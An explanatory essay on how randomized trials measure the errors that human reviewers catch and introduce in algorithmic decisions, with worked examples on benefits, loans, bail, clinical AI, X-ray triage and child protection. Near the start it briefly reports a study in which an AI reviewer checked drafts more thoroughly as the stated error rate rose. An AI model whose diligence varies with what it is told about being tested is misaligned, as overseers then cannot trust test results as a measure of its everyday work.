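Reviewers who catch most planted errors may catch a smaller share of the algorithm's own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated checker for software that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Checks that relied on a language model's judgment withheld 70 to 90 percent of the planted errors, depending on the kind. The checker's overall score withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the software itself produced. The higher figures also overstate how well the checker detected planted errors, since it withheld at least a third of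 the same answers before anyone planted an error in them. People plant errors they can imagine, and these may be easier to find than the ones an algorithm makes. The evidence here is about software, but this explanation probably applies to human reviewers too.

Planting errors can also change how carefully reviewers look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that contained either no defect or a single wrong figure, such as one with transposed digits. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. Caseworkers who learn that their manager has doubled the number of errors in the queue may do the same, in which case the test would overstate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day. Nine lookups were enough to find every planted defect in the experiment, but lookups may not reveal an algorithm's error in a benefit claim, for example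 when the claimant never sent the relevant payslip.

Planted errors also do not show how many real errors there are. *To Err Is Human* estimated its checker's recall by inserting 90 mistakes into copies of papers, but the calculation ignores any mistakes already in those papers. A benefits agency also risks making wrong payments if it fails to remove every planted error in time. The method is more useful for comparing two teams or two time limits on the same set of errors than for measuring the share of errors reviewers catch in daily work.

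### Waiting to see what happens

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a borrower repays or defaults on a loan, or a claimant wins an appeal. Organisations often record these outcomes anyway, so collecting them takes little extra work, but they can take years to arrive and often reveal one kind of error more than another. Claimants who receive too much have no reason to appeal, for example, so a count based on appeals would miss most overpayments.

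Lending has the same selective labels problem as bail, because a lender observes repayment only on the loans it grants. If a reviewer denies an application that the algorithm approved, the lender will not learn whether the reviewer prevented a default or turned away someone who would have repaid.

One response is to look at similar applicants who did get loans. But reviewers may have denied a loan because of something the database doesn't contain, such as what the applicant said on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selective labels are a harder problem when the decision-maker has such information. To get exact answers, it assumes that among applicants with the same recorded details, who gets a loan is unrelated to who would repay, and that applicants of every kind have some chance of getting one. A lender can rarely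 check either assumption about its own reviewers, but an automated-only arm makes the assumptions unnecessary for some cases.

### An invented loan trial

All the figures in this example are invented. A lender receives 20,000 applications for loans on fixed terms and randomly assigns 10,000 to each arm. The correct decision is to approve applicants who would repay and deny those who would default. In each arm, the algorithm approves 7,000 applications and denies 3,000. In the automated-only arm, 700 of the approved loans default.

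In the review arm, reviewers look at every application. They deny 300 of the 7,000 that the algorithm approved, and 580 of the remaining 6,700 loans default. They also approve 900 of the 3,000 that the algorithm denied, and 700 of those 900 loans are repaid and 200 default.

The lender wants to know how many of the 300 denials were right. The argument below is worked out here from the definitions. Let T stand for whether the applicant would default on a loan or repay it.

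1. In the automated-only arm, everyone the algorithm approves gets a loan, so the lender sees all the defaults in this group. There are 700.
2. The lottery makes the two arms alike on average. Of the 7,000 applicants whom the algorithm approved in the review arm, about 700 would therefore also default if they all got loans. In symbols, Pr(A = approve, T = default) is the same in both arms.
3. In the review arm, each of these would-be defaulters either got a loan anyway or met a reviewer who denied it. So Pr(A = approve, T = default) = Pr(A = approve, D = approve, T = default) + Pr(A = approve, D = deny, T = default).
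4. The lender can see the defaults on loans that reviewers let through, which number 580. Subtracting gives 700 − 580 = 120 bad loans that reviewers stopped. The other 180 denials went to applicants who would have repaid.

The algorithm's denials are simpler to analyse. Reviewers approved 900 of these applicants, who then received loans, and their later behaviour shows that 700 of the approvals were right and 200 were wrong. This count doesn't need the automated-only arm. This table combines the two parts.

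| Algorithm | Reviewer | Applications | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 6,700 | 6,120 | 580 |
| Approve | Deny | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Deny | Approve | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Deny | Deny | 2,100 | unknown | unknown |

Reviewers caught 120 + 700 = 820 errors and introduced 180 + 200 = 380. The lender knows these totals even though it never saw what would have happened with the 300 loans that reviewers stopped and cannot tell which 120 of those applicants would have defaulted.

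The last row stays unknown because neither arm lends to the 2,100 applicants whom both the algorithm and the reviewers denied. Any of them who would have repaid is an error the reviewers missed, and a bigger trial would not reveal how many there are. If all 2,100 would have defaulted, the algorithm made 1,400 errors and the capture rate is 59 percent. If all of them would have repaid, it made 3,500 errors and the rate is 23 percent. The trial therefore identifies the number of errors caught but not the overall capture rate. It does identify the rate for bad approvals alone, since reviewers stopped 120 of 700, or 17 percent.

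The lender could close the gap by lending to a random sample of the applicants in the last row and seeing who repays. This would cost money, since the algorithm and a reviewer have both predicted that these applicants will default. The range from 23 to 59 percent gives some idea of what the information would be worth.

The figure of 120 compares two different groups of applicants, so it is also subject to chance, unlike a count based on a panel. With 7,000 approvals in each arm, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 190.

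### What the subtraction assumes

The lender must log the algorithm's original decision, A, in both arms. Without it, the lender could not tell the 300 applications that only the reviewers rejected from the 2,100 that both the reviewers and the algorithm rejected, or the 900 that only the reviewers approved from the 6,700 that both approved.

The subtraction also requires that review affect repayment only through the decision to approve or deny. If reviewers' phone calls about the repayment schedule keep 50 borrowers from defaulting, the 6,700 loans will have 50 fewer defaults, and the subtraction will count these as bad loans that reviewers stopped, even though reviewers approved them. The same happens if reviewers reduce the size of risky loans instead of denying them. Fixed loan terms remove the second problem. A rule against contacting applicants would remove the first, but it would also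 make reviewers worse at their job.

The last assumption is no interference between cases. Suppose the 900 loans that reviewers rescued use up the month's funds, so the lender turns away some applicants in the automated-only arm whom the algorithm approved. Any defaults those applicants would have had never happen, so the figure of 700 is too low and the lender underestimates how many bad loans its reviewers stopped.

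The data can occasionally reveal an error in the estimate. Reviewers denied 300 approved applications, so they must have stopped between 0 and 300 bad loans. An estimate outside that range means either an unlucky draw in the lottery or a false assumption.

### Bail in Dane County

The bail trial in Dane County reversed the design of the loan trial. A judge decided every case, and the lottery determined only whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice, so no group shows what the algorithm would have done alone.

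The trial provides a baseline for disagreement, which the benefits agency lacks. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 232 of the 948 hearings with a printout. It also differed in 284 of the 943 hearings without one, where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and so couldn't have been overriding it. Most of the apparent overrides therefore probably reflect the judge's own view of the case rather than a reaction to the algorithm.

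Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with selective labels in these data using a subtraction similar to the lender's. They count as errors both unnecessary demands for cash bail and releases of people who then get into trouble. The data show the mistaken releases in both groups but the unnecessary demands for bail in neither. Because of the lottery, though, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is the same in both groups. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, he or she must have demanded bail from correspondingly fewer of them.

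The preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues illustrate this for new criminal activity. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4 percent) were released and had no new criminal activity. With it, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1 percent). Unnecessary demands for bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although no one knows how many there were in either group. Releases followed by new criminal activity fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Together, these changes lower the judge's estimated error rate by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, consistent with the conclusion that the advice made no significant difference.

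So the trial identifies the difference between the two error rates but not either rate itself. The same is true for the lender. Its review arm has 820 − 380 = 440 fewer wrong decisions than its automated-only arm, however many of the 2,100 applicants in the last row of the table were good, because similar people went without loans in both arms.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at people for whom the algorithm recommended bail, to see whether the judge overrode it correctly. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge clearly better at identifying those who would have stayed out of trouble. For the algorithm deciding alone, they could only calculate a range, which narrows the more often the judge and the algorithm agree. They could still conclude that the algorithm would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They note that a trial could include an arm in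 which the algorithm decides alone, which would bring it closer to the loan trial.

### Which decisions count as errors

The definition that Ben-Michael and colleagues use depends on only one potential outcome, what the person would do if released without cash bail. But a judge might reasonably also ask whether detention would change what the person does. Imai and colleagues therefore sort people into principal strata, groups defined by what each person would do under each of the two decisions.

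- Safe cases would stay out of trouble whether the judge detained or released them.
- Preventable cases would get into trouble only if the judge released them.
- Risky cases would get into trouble either way.

The judge should release people in the safe group and detain people in the preventable group. For people in the risky group, the right decision depends on how society weighs the burden of detaining them. Imai and colleagues assume that detention never makes misconduct more likely, which rules out a fourth group of people who would commit misconduct only if detained.

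A court record rarely settles which group a person belongs to. Someone who commits a new offence after release may be preventable or risky, and someone who stays out of trouble in detention may be safe or preventable. Even so, the lottery reveals something about each group. If the printout affects behaviour only through the judge's decision, it can change the overall rate of misconduct only by changing what happens to preventable people. This gives

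effect of the printout on detention of preventable people = (misconduct rate without the printout − misconduct rate with it) ÷ (share of people who are preventable).

The trial identifies the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator. Because the denominator is a share and cannot be negative, the lottery identifies whether the printout led the judge to detain more or fewer preventable people, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the effect, Imai and colleagues have to assume that they know everything relevant that the judge knew. They doubt this assumption because defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about an arrested person's job or family, and they test how far their results depend on it.

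The size of the preventable group mattered a great deal. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printouts moved bail decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with a high risk score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent could leave on a signed promise when the court had the printout, compared with 58 percent when it did not. But the rate of new criminal activity did not change significantly (28 percent with printouts and 27 percent without), and neither did any other outcome.

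Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrested people. If so, the choice between release and bail could prevent misconduct in only a small minority of cases, however accurate the advice. Their other explanation is that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. They present both as best guesses.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that harsher decisions never backfire. It adds a fourth group, "backlash", for people who would get into trouble only if the judge demanded cash bail. Its data come from a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where judges disagreed with the same scoring tool in the opposite direction from judges in Dane County. When Utah judges did not see the score, they demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of cases,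 compared with 9.4 percent in Dane County.

Within two years, police had rearrested 14.0 percent of the people in that Utah group who had to post bail against the recommendation, and 9.8 percent of those whom both the judge and the algorithm would release. These figures do not establish that the judges were right, because the lottery does not show how the people who had to post bail would have behaved without that requirement. Utah judges made these decisions from paper files with no hearing, and Imai, Shin and their co-authors obtained the same files. It is therefore more plausible to assume that two people with similar files differ only by chance in what the judge decided than it is in Dane County, where lawyers spoke to the judge in person.

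## How caught errors add up to the total effect, or fail to

In the invented benefits trial, caseworkers caught 480 errors and introduced 220, a net gain of 260. But 300 correct payments arrived after day 30, so 40 more people lacked a correct payment at day 30. Among 10,000 claims, that is a total effect of 0.4 percentage points.

Some of the late payments may also have been corrected. If a caseworker raises an amount on day 25 and the payment goes out on day 34, the caseworker has caught an error but the claimant still lacks a correct payment at day 30. Such a claim is counted in both the 480 and the 300, so the two entries cancel and the total is still correct.

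### The same claims at day 90

Suppose the agency looks again at day 90 (these figures are also invented). All 300 late payments have arrived, and the agency has corrected some wrong amounts on appeal. In the automated-only arm, appeals corrected 300 of the 800 errors, leaving 500 people without a correct payment. In the review arm, appeals corrected 100 missed errors and 80 introduced ones out of 540 wrong amounts, leaving 360.

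Review now looks better by 140 people, or 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.0). The table groups the claims by what caseworkers do with them, or would have done in the automated-only arm, and shows how many people in each group lack a correct payment.

| Kind of claim | Day 30, automated-only | Day 30, review | Day 90, automated-only | Day 90, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
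| 480 errors that caseworkers catch | 480 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| 320 errors that caseworkers miss | 320 | 320 | 220 | 220 |
| 220 right amounts that caseworkers make wrong | 0 | 220 | 0 | 140 |
| 300 correct payments that review delays | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 800 | 840 | 500 | 360 |

The caseworkers' work and the 480 errors they caught were the same at both dates. The effect changed sign because a delay ends by itself, while a wrong amount usually lasts until someone complains.

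Neither date is the correct one. A payment that is in order by day 90 does little for a claimant who was evicted on day 40. An agency worried about such hardship could instead count the days each claimant spent without the right payment, which would include both delays and lasting errors.

### Errors caught and harms prevented

Catching an error prevents a harm only if the person's potential outcomes differ, so that they would lack a correct payment without review and have one with it. Of the 480 people whose errors caseworkers caught, 200 would have had the right amount by day 90 anyway, because they would have appealed and won. Caseworkers prevented a lasting harm for the other 280. Similarly, the 220 errors that caseworkers introduced still hurt only 140 people at day 90, so the difference is 280 − 140 = 140 people.

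The agency could not get the figure of 200 directly from its records, because nobody knows which errors in the automated-only arm a caseworker would have caught. It could calculate the figure as follows.

1. In the review arm, appeals repaired 100 of the errors that caseworkers missed.
2. Because of the lottery, the automated-only arm contains about as many errors of the kind caseworkers miss. If those claimants appeal just as often when no caseworker has looked at their file, appeals repaired about 100 of these errors too.
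3. Appeals repaired 300 errors in the automated-only arm, so the other 200 were errors of the kind caseworkers catch.

The assumption in the second step may well be false, since a claimant may be less inclined to appeal after a person has confirmed the amount. Suppose that without review 150 of those claimants would have appealed successfully instead of 100. Then only 150 of the caught errors would have been corrected on appeal anyway, and catches prevented 330 harms instead of 280. But review also discouraged 50 appeals that would have succeeded, so the total is still 330 − 140 − 50 = 140. The trial measures this total whether or not review discourages appeals, but the number of harms that catches prevented depends on the assumption.

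### When net corrections equal the total effect

Net corrections are caught errors minus introduced errors. If the outcome is whether the final amount is wrong, they equal the total effect by definition. For a later outcome, such as payment by day 30 or rent arrears, the two are equal if, in both arms, claimants suffer the bad outcome exactly when the final amount is wrong. That requires several conditions, each of which can easily fail.

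For caught errors to add up to the total effect, the algorithm has to make the same errors with or without review. Suppose engineers know that a caseworker will see every claim in the review arm, so they have the algorithm estimate missing income there instead of asking the claimant. The algorithm now makes 1,000 errors in that arm instead of 800, and caseworkers catch all 200 extra errors, which raises their total from 480 to 680. Claimants are no better off, because the algorithm would not have made those 200 errors without review.

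Review also has to affect claimants only through the amount. The 300 late payments violate this condition because they are a harm that the count of caught errors leaves out. Review can also help claimants without catching any errors. Suppose an algorithm sets every amount correctly, but 150 of every 10,000 payments bounce because the claimant has changed banks. Caseworkers call each claimant to confirm the account details and change none of the decisions. The capture rate is undefined because there are no errors to divide by, but review gets 150 more people paid per 10,000, a benefit of 1.5 percentage points.

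For caught errors to add up to the total effect, any wrong amount that a reviewer doesn't correct must still be wrong when the outcome is measured. Appeals broke this condition at day 90. Suppose, as a more extreme case, that the algorithm misreads 400 dates of birth and awards those claimants nothing. Caseworkers in the review arm catch all 400 errors. In the automated-only arm, all 400 claimants receive a letter announcing an award of zero and call the helpline, which fixes the mistake within a week. The capture rate is 100 percent and review has no effect on correct payment at day 30, though it spares 400 people an alarming letter.

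When the outcome is an amount of money, the size of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the errors that caseworkers catch average £10 a month and the ones they introduce average £40. Then 480 catches remove £4,800 of error a month, and 220 introduced errors add £8,800. The caseworkers correct 260 more errors than they introduce, but claimants' payments end up further from the right amounts by a total of £4,000 a month.

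Finally, reviewing one claim must not change what happens to another, which is hard to guarantee when the same staff handle all the claims. Net corrections can also match the total effect by chance, for instance if phone calls fix 300 payments that would have bounced while the queue delays 300 others.

### How many people review helped

The total effect is an average, so harm that review does to some people can cancel out the help it gives others. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from online experiments. Half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked and persuaded every user who would not have. Both possibilities produce the same data, however large the experiment.

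The claims trial has the same problem if the agency keeps only the final amounts and a panel's verdicts on them. The panel finds errors in 8.0 percent of decisions in the automated-only arm and 5.4 percent in the review arm, but these two rates don't determine what share of claimants had a wrong decision corrected.

Call the shares of caught, missed and introduced errors c, m and i. Without review, the wrong decisions are those that reviewers would catch or miss, so c + m = 8.0. With review, the wrong decisions are the missed and introduced ones, so m + i = 5.4. Subtracting gives c − i = 2.6. The first two equations can't determine all three shares, but no share can be negative, so c is at least 2.6 (where i = 0) and at most 8.0 (where m = 0). Any value in that range fits the data.

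| | Caught | Missed | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people helped | 2.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Most people helped | 8.0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| What the log shows | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

In the first row, caseworkers never change a correct amount to a wrong one. In the second, they fix every mistake the algorithm makes but add many of their own. The trial's error rates are the same for both teams, though a manager would want to treat them very differently.

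*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomized trial cannot identify the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions, and that people commonly misunderstand this. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) derives limits for a medical trial in the same way as above, from four unknown shares that must add up to one. Kallus proves that the share harmed can be determined exactly only when outcomes in at least one arm don't vary among people with the same recorded details. For example, if caseworkers left no wrong amounts, missed and introduced errors would both be zero, and the caseworkers must have caught the full 8.0 percent.

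Recorded details about claimants can narrow the range. Suppose half the claimants are employees and half are self-employed. Review cuts the error rate from 14 to 5 percent among the self-employed and raises it from 2 to 5.8 percent among employees. The overall rates are still 8.0 percent without review and 5.4 percent with it. Review must have helped at least 9 percent of the self-employed, which is 4.5 percent of everyone, so the range for people helped shrinks to between 4.5 and 8.0 percent. It must also have harmed at least 3.8 percent of employees, or 1.9 percent of everyone. The agency would then know, without any log, that the policy reduces errors overall but gives wrong amounts to some people who would otherwise have received the right ones.

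An analyst can also get a single number by adding an assumption. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) studies one called comonotonicity, which rules out one person doing better than another under one treatment and worse under the other. It suggests this is plausible when two treatments differ only in intensity or delivery, such as two dosing schedules for one drug. In the claims trial, review reduced errors overall, so the assumption implies that it never turned a right amount into a wrong one and that caseworkers helped exactly 2.6 percent of claims. The log shows that the assumption is wrong, because caseworkers turned a right amount into a wrong one on 220 claims. An agency without a log could not have detected this.

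The agency can see how review changed the decision on each claim because the log records the decision the claim would have received without review. It has no such record for what happens to people later, such as whether a claimant whose amount a caseworker raised would otherwise have fallen behind on rent. A hospital likewise has no record of whether a patient would have recovered without a changed prescription. For these outcomes, the agency or hospital can find only a range for the share of people review helped. At day 90, 5.0 percent of people lacked a correct payment without review and 3.6 percent lacked one with it. From these rates alone, review could have helped anywhere from 1.4 to 5.0 percent of people.

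### Splitting the effect into routes

A manager who learns that review did slight harm at day 30 will want to know whether the decisions or the queue caused it. Mediation analysis tries to answer this by dividing the total effect into the part that comes from changes to the algorithm's decision and the part that comes from everything else.

The division needs a third potential outcome, which can be written Y(1, A). It is what would happen to a claim that went through the whole review process, with its wait and its phone calls, if the agency then paid the algorithm's amount regardless of what the caseworker concluded. The total effect splits into

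E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(1, A)] + E[Y(1, A) − Y(0)].

The first term on the right is the effect of changing decisions, and the second is the effect of everything else about review. For the 9,300 claims that caseworkers left unchanged, Y(1, A) equals Y(1), which the agency has on record, but nobody observes Y(1, A) for the 700 claims they changed.

Payment by day 30 is an easy case because it depends only on the amount and the date. Suppose all 300 late payments were on claims that caseworkers didn't change. Had the agency paid the algorithm's amounts after the same delays, 800 people would have received wrong amounts and 300 would have received right ones late, so 1,100 would not have received the right amount by day 30. Delay therefore lowered the share paid correctly by day 30 by 3.0 percentage points and changed decisions raised it by 2.6, for a total effect of a 0.4-point decrease.

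Rent arrears follow no such rule. To fill in the missing outcomes for the 700 changed claims, an analyst would use similar claims that caseworkers left unchanged and assume that, among claims with the same records, chance determined which ones were changed. The lottery doesn't support this assumption, because it decided only which claims went to review, and caseworkers decided which amounts to change. They may correct more errors for claimants who answer the phone, and those claimants may also be better at keeping up with the rent. The analyst would then mistake this difference between claimants for an effect of the corrections.

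The phone calls create a further difficulty even if the agency records them. One call may lead both to a corrected amount and to a second benefit, which helps with the rent whatever the amount. Review causes the call, which affects both the decision and the outcome. Comparing only claims with the same calls would leave out part of review's effect, and ignoring the calls would count the second benefit's help as an effect of the correction.

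A third randomized arm could supply the missing average. Caseworkers would review the claims in this arm as usual, but the agency would pay the algorithm's amounts anyway. It would have to send people wrong payments after its staff had found the errors, which few agencies could defend. A milder version would delay the algorithm's payments for as long as review normally takes. That would isolate the effect of the delay, but not of the calls.

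### Clinicians in Kenya

Three recent trials measured both an intermediate result and a later outcome that people hoped it would improve, and they show how much the effects on the two can differ. In all three, people make the decisions in both arms, and random assignment determines what help an AI system gives them, so none of the trials randomizes review of an automated decision.

The clearest example is a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to a company called Penda Health. The participants were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. A lottery gave 52 of them a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read their notes during each visit and displayed green, yellow or red alerts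 with advice they could ignore. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, describes the tool as a safety net to prevent errors.

Experts then graded the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0 percent).

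After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a confidence interval from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic provided 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool and 9 percent of those in the group without it. Neither the adjusted nor the raw difference is significant, and failures were rarer than expected, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit.

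*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a statement from the University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the trial, gives an explanation similar to the invented helpline example. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that clear up without treatment. Correcting a poor treatment plan for such a patient fixes a real error, but the patient would have been well by day 14 anyway.

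The gap may also exist because the experts graded what officers wrote down. A tool that comments on notes might improve the notes more than the care. The prescribing results give this some support. Among patients with a fever and other closely watched groups, the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in needless malaria drugs, although some of these groups were small.

The red alerts show how hard it is to count catches, even with an expert panel. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 92 percent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 72 percent of cases. These figures describe how officers responded to the advice but cannot show how many patients did better because of it.

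### Chest X-rays in England

A trial called LungIMPACT found a similar split in time rather than quality. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. AI software marked suspicious areas on every image. On randomly chosen days it also moved abnormal images up the list so that staff could report on them sooner. Reporters saw the markings on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue.

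With prioritization, the median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. For the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, not a significant difference. The median time to a CT scan, the usual next step, was 53 days in both groups. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 people in the whole trial had one that soon.

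An earlier and much smaller trial by some of the same researchers did speed up diagnosis. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious images straight to a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. This policy changed the next step as well as the report, whereas the policy in the larger trial only made the report faster.

The small size of the gain in reporting time partly explains the null result. Reporting was about 13 hours faster, and even if patients had received the full benefit, their 46-day wait would have been shortened by little more than half a day. The gain may have been larger for the abnormal images that moved up the list. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 days. Its results are good evidence against a large benefit, but it could not have detected one as small as the gain in reporting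 time.

They also report 53 people with cancer whose X-rays the software had marked as abnormal and the radiology report had called normal. These people waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist found something and 177 days when neither did. The 68-day difference between the first two groups may not all be harm from missed alarms, because tumours that radiologists overlook may be smaller or fainter and might take longer to diagnose even if radiologists followed every alarm.

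### Child protection in Colorado

In the third trial the outcome improved, but the most obvious measure of how workers used the algorithm didn't change. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a county in Colorado where small teams of social workers decide each morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 percent. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 according to the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery among households determined whether the team could see the scores. The trial covered 4,681 children.

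Teams that saw the scores did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams that didn't. Grimon and Mills reported a slight move away from high scores in an earlier draft, but they now trace it to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where no one consulted the tool. Anyone who judged the tool by how often workers' decisions agreed with it would have concluded that it did nothing.

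Harm to children nevertheless appears to have fallen. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the scores (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower (p = 0.068). This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the researchers named the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of the visits gives a less certain result (p = 0.100). The rate of repeat reports about the same children did not change significantly.

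Grimon and Mills argue that the scores helped, even though workers did not follow them, because teams chose better which children to investigate, using information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the latest call. Their main evidence is that children whom teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards when the team had seen the scores. The groups with and without scores were alike at the start, so teams that saw scores must have been better at picking out the children in more danger. Investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the group without.

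This claim is about how the scores had their effect, and the lottery supports only part of it because teams chose whom to investigate. The claim assumes that seeing a score changed nothing else for the children the teams did not investigate. Some of those children's families get a visit from a support worker or an offer of voluntary services, and Grimon and Mills checked that the overall level of these did not change. They also found that team notes mentioned family structure and the timing of events slightly more often when scores were available. They can't say whether the number itself mattered or whether seeing any number reminded workers to consider the family's history.

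The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires investigations in some cases whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assume, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even so, outcomes were slightly better under workers who had the scores than in the estimate for the algorithm alone. The difference is not statistically significant, and the estimate depends on how much good an investigation does, which the trial did not measure.

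## Which cases get reviewed

In the invented trial so far, a caseworker has looked at every claim in the review arm. Many agencies could not afford that, and a review policy may send only some claims to a person. The process that decides which ones is called selection into review. Under such a policy, a person may not examine every claim assigned to the review arm, so an agency can report an effect per claim assigned or per claim examined.

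### A policy that reviews a quarter of claims

In this variant of the benefits trial, which is also invented, the algorithm flags 2,500 of the 10,000 claims in each arm as uncertain, for example because a claimant's income jumped between two payslips. Caseworkers in the review arm examine only the flagged claims, and the agency pays the algorithm's amount on the other 7,500. Of the algorithm's 800 errors, 500 are in the flagged claims. Caseworkers catch 300 of those and introduce 100 new ones, so 600 wrong amounts remain in the review arm. For now, the outcome is whether the final amount is wrong.

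The agency could quote any of four numbers.

| Number | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate among reviewed claims | 300 ÷ 500 | 60% |
| Capture rate among all claims | 300 ÷ 800 | 37.5% |
| Effect per claim assigned to the review arm | 8.0% − 6.0% | 2.0 points fewer errors |
| Effect per claim reviewed | (300 − 100) ÷ 2,500 | 8 points fewer errors |

The overall capture rate depends on the flags as well as the caseworkers. The algorithm flagged 62.5 percent of its errors and caseworkers caught 60 percent of those, so they caught 37.5 percent of all errors. Even perfect caseworkers would catch only 62.5 percent, because nobody reviews the other 300 errors. The algorithm was wrong but confident in those cases, perhaps because it misread a date of birth. If the agency picked 2,500 claims by lottery instead, they would contain only about 200 errors, and perfect caseworkers would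 catch at most 25 percent of all errors. An agency with a low overall capture rate may therefore need to improve its flagging more than its caseworkers' reviews.

The effect per claim assigned is the total effect of the policy, including the 7,500 claims that nobody opens. Those claims complicate the analysis only when the agency wants to learn what review does to a claim that someone examines, a purpose that *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* calls explanatory.

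### Why reviewed claims look worse

Suppose a journalist obtains records from the review arm only. Of the claims that caseworkers examined, 12 percent ended with a wrong amount, compared with 4 percent of the claims that nobody examined, so caseworkers seem to triple the error rate.

| Claims ending with a wrong amount | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-only arm | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 300 of 7,500 (4%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |
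| Review arm | 300 of 2,500 (12%) | 300 of 7,500 (4%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) |

The missing comparison is with flagged claims in the automated-only arm, 20 percent of which ended with errors. Flagged claims were therefore harder from the start, and review improved them. The journalist made the same mistake as someone who compares the difficult claims that managers send to caseworkers with the easy ones. This mistake is possible even in a perfectly run trial, because the lottery does not make reviewed and unreviewed claims alike within one arm.

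Doctors call this problem confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects how the patient fares. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, give the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers developed to cause fewer stomach and bowel complications than older ones. Doctors tended to prescribe them to patients already at higher risk of such complications. In medical records, patients on COX-2 inhibitors therefore had more complications than patients on the older drugs, and adjusting for the recorded risk factors did not fully remove the difference.

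### Comparing flagged claims across arms

The agency can avoid this problem by comparing flagged claims in the review arm with flagged claims in the automated-only arm. Their error rates are 12 and 20 percent, so review reduced the error rate among flagged claims by 8 percentage points. This comparison is as sound as the main one. The algorithm flags claims before the lottery, so the lottery cannot affect which claims are flagged, and it divides flagged claims at random just as it divides all claims.

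The agency must have the flag for claims in both arms, and the flag must depend only on information that existed before assignment. The agency could compute the flags afterwards by running the same version of the algorithm on the original records. The comparison would fail if assignment could alter the flag, for instance if the agency retrained the algorithm on caseworkers' corrections and applied the new version only to the review arm. A simple check is to compare the number of flagged claims in each arm. A difference as large as 2,500 versus 2,800 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

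Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, address the same situation in online experiments, where only some users, whom they call triggered, reach the feature under test. They warn that complicated triggering conditions often produce lopsided counts, which make the comparison untrustworthy.

When the counts are sound, comparing only the flagged claims also gives a more precise estimate of the total effect. Multiplying the 8-point difference among flagged claims by their 25 percent share gives 2.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 2.5. Comparing the whole arms also gives 2.0 points, but the interval is wider, about 1.3 to 2.7, because it includes chance differences among the unflagged claims.

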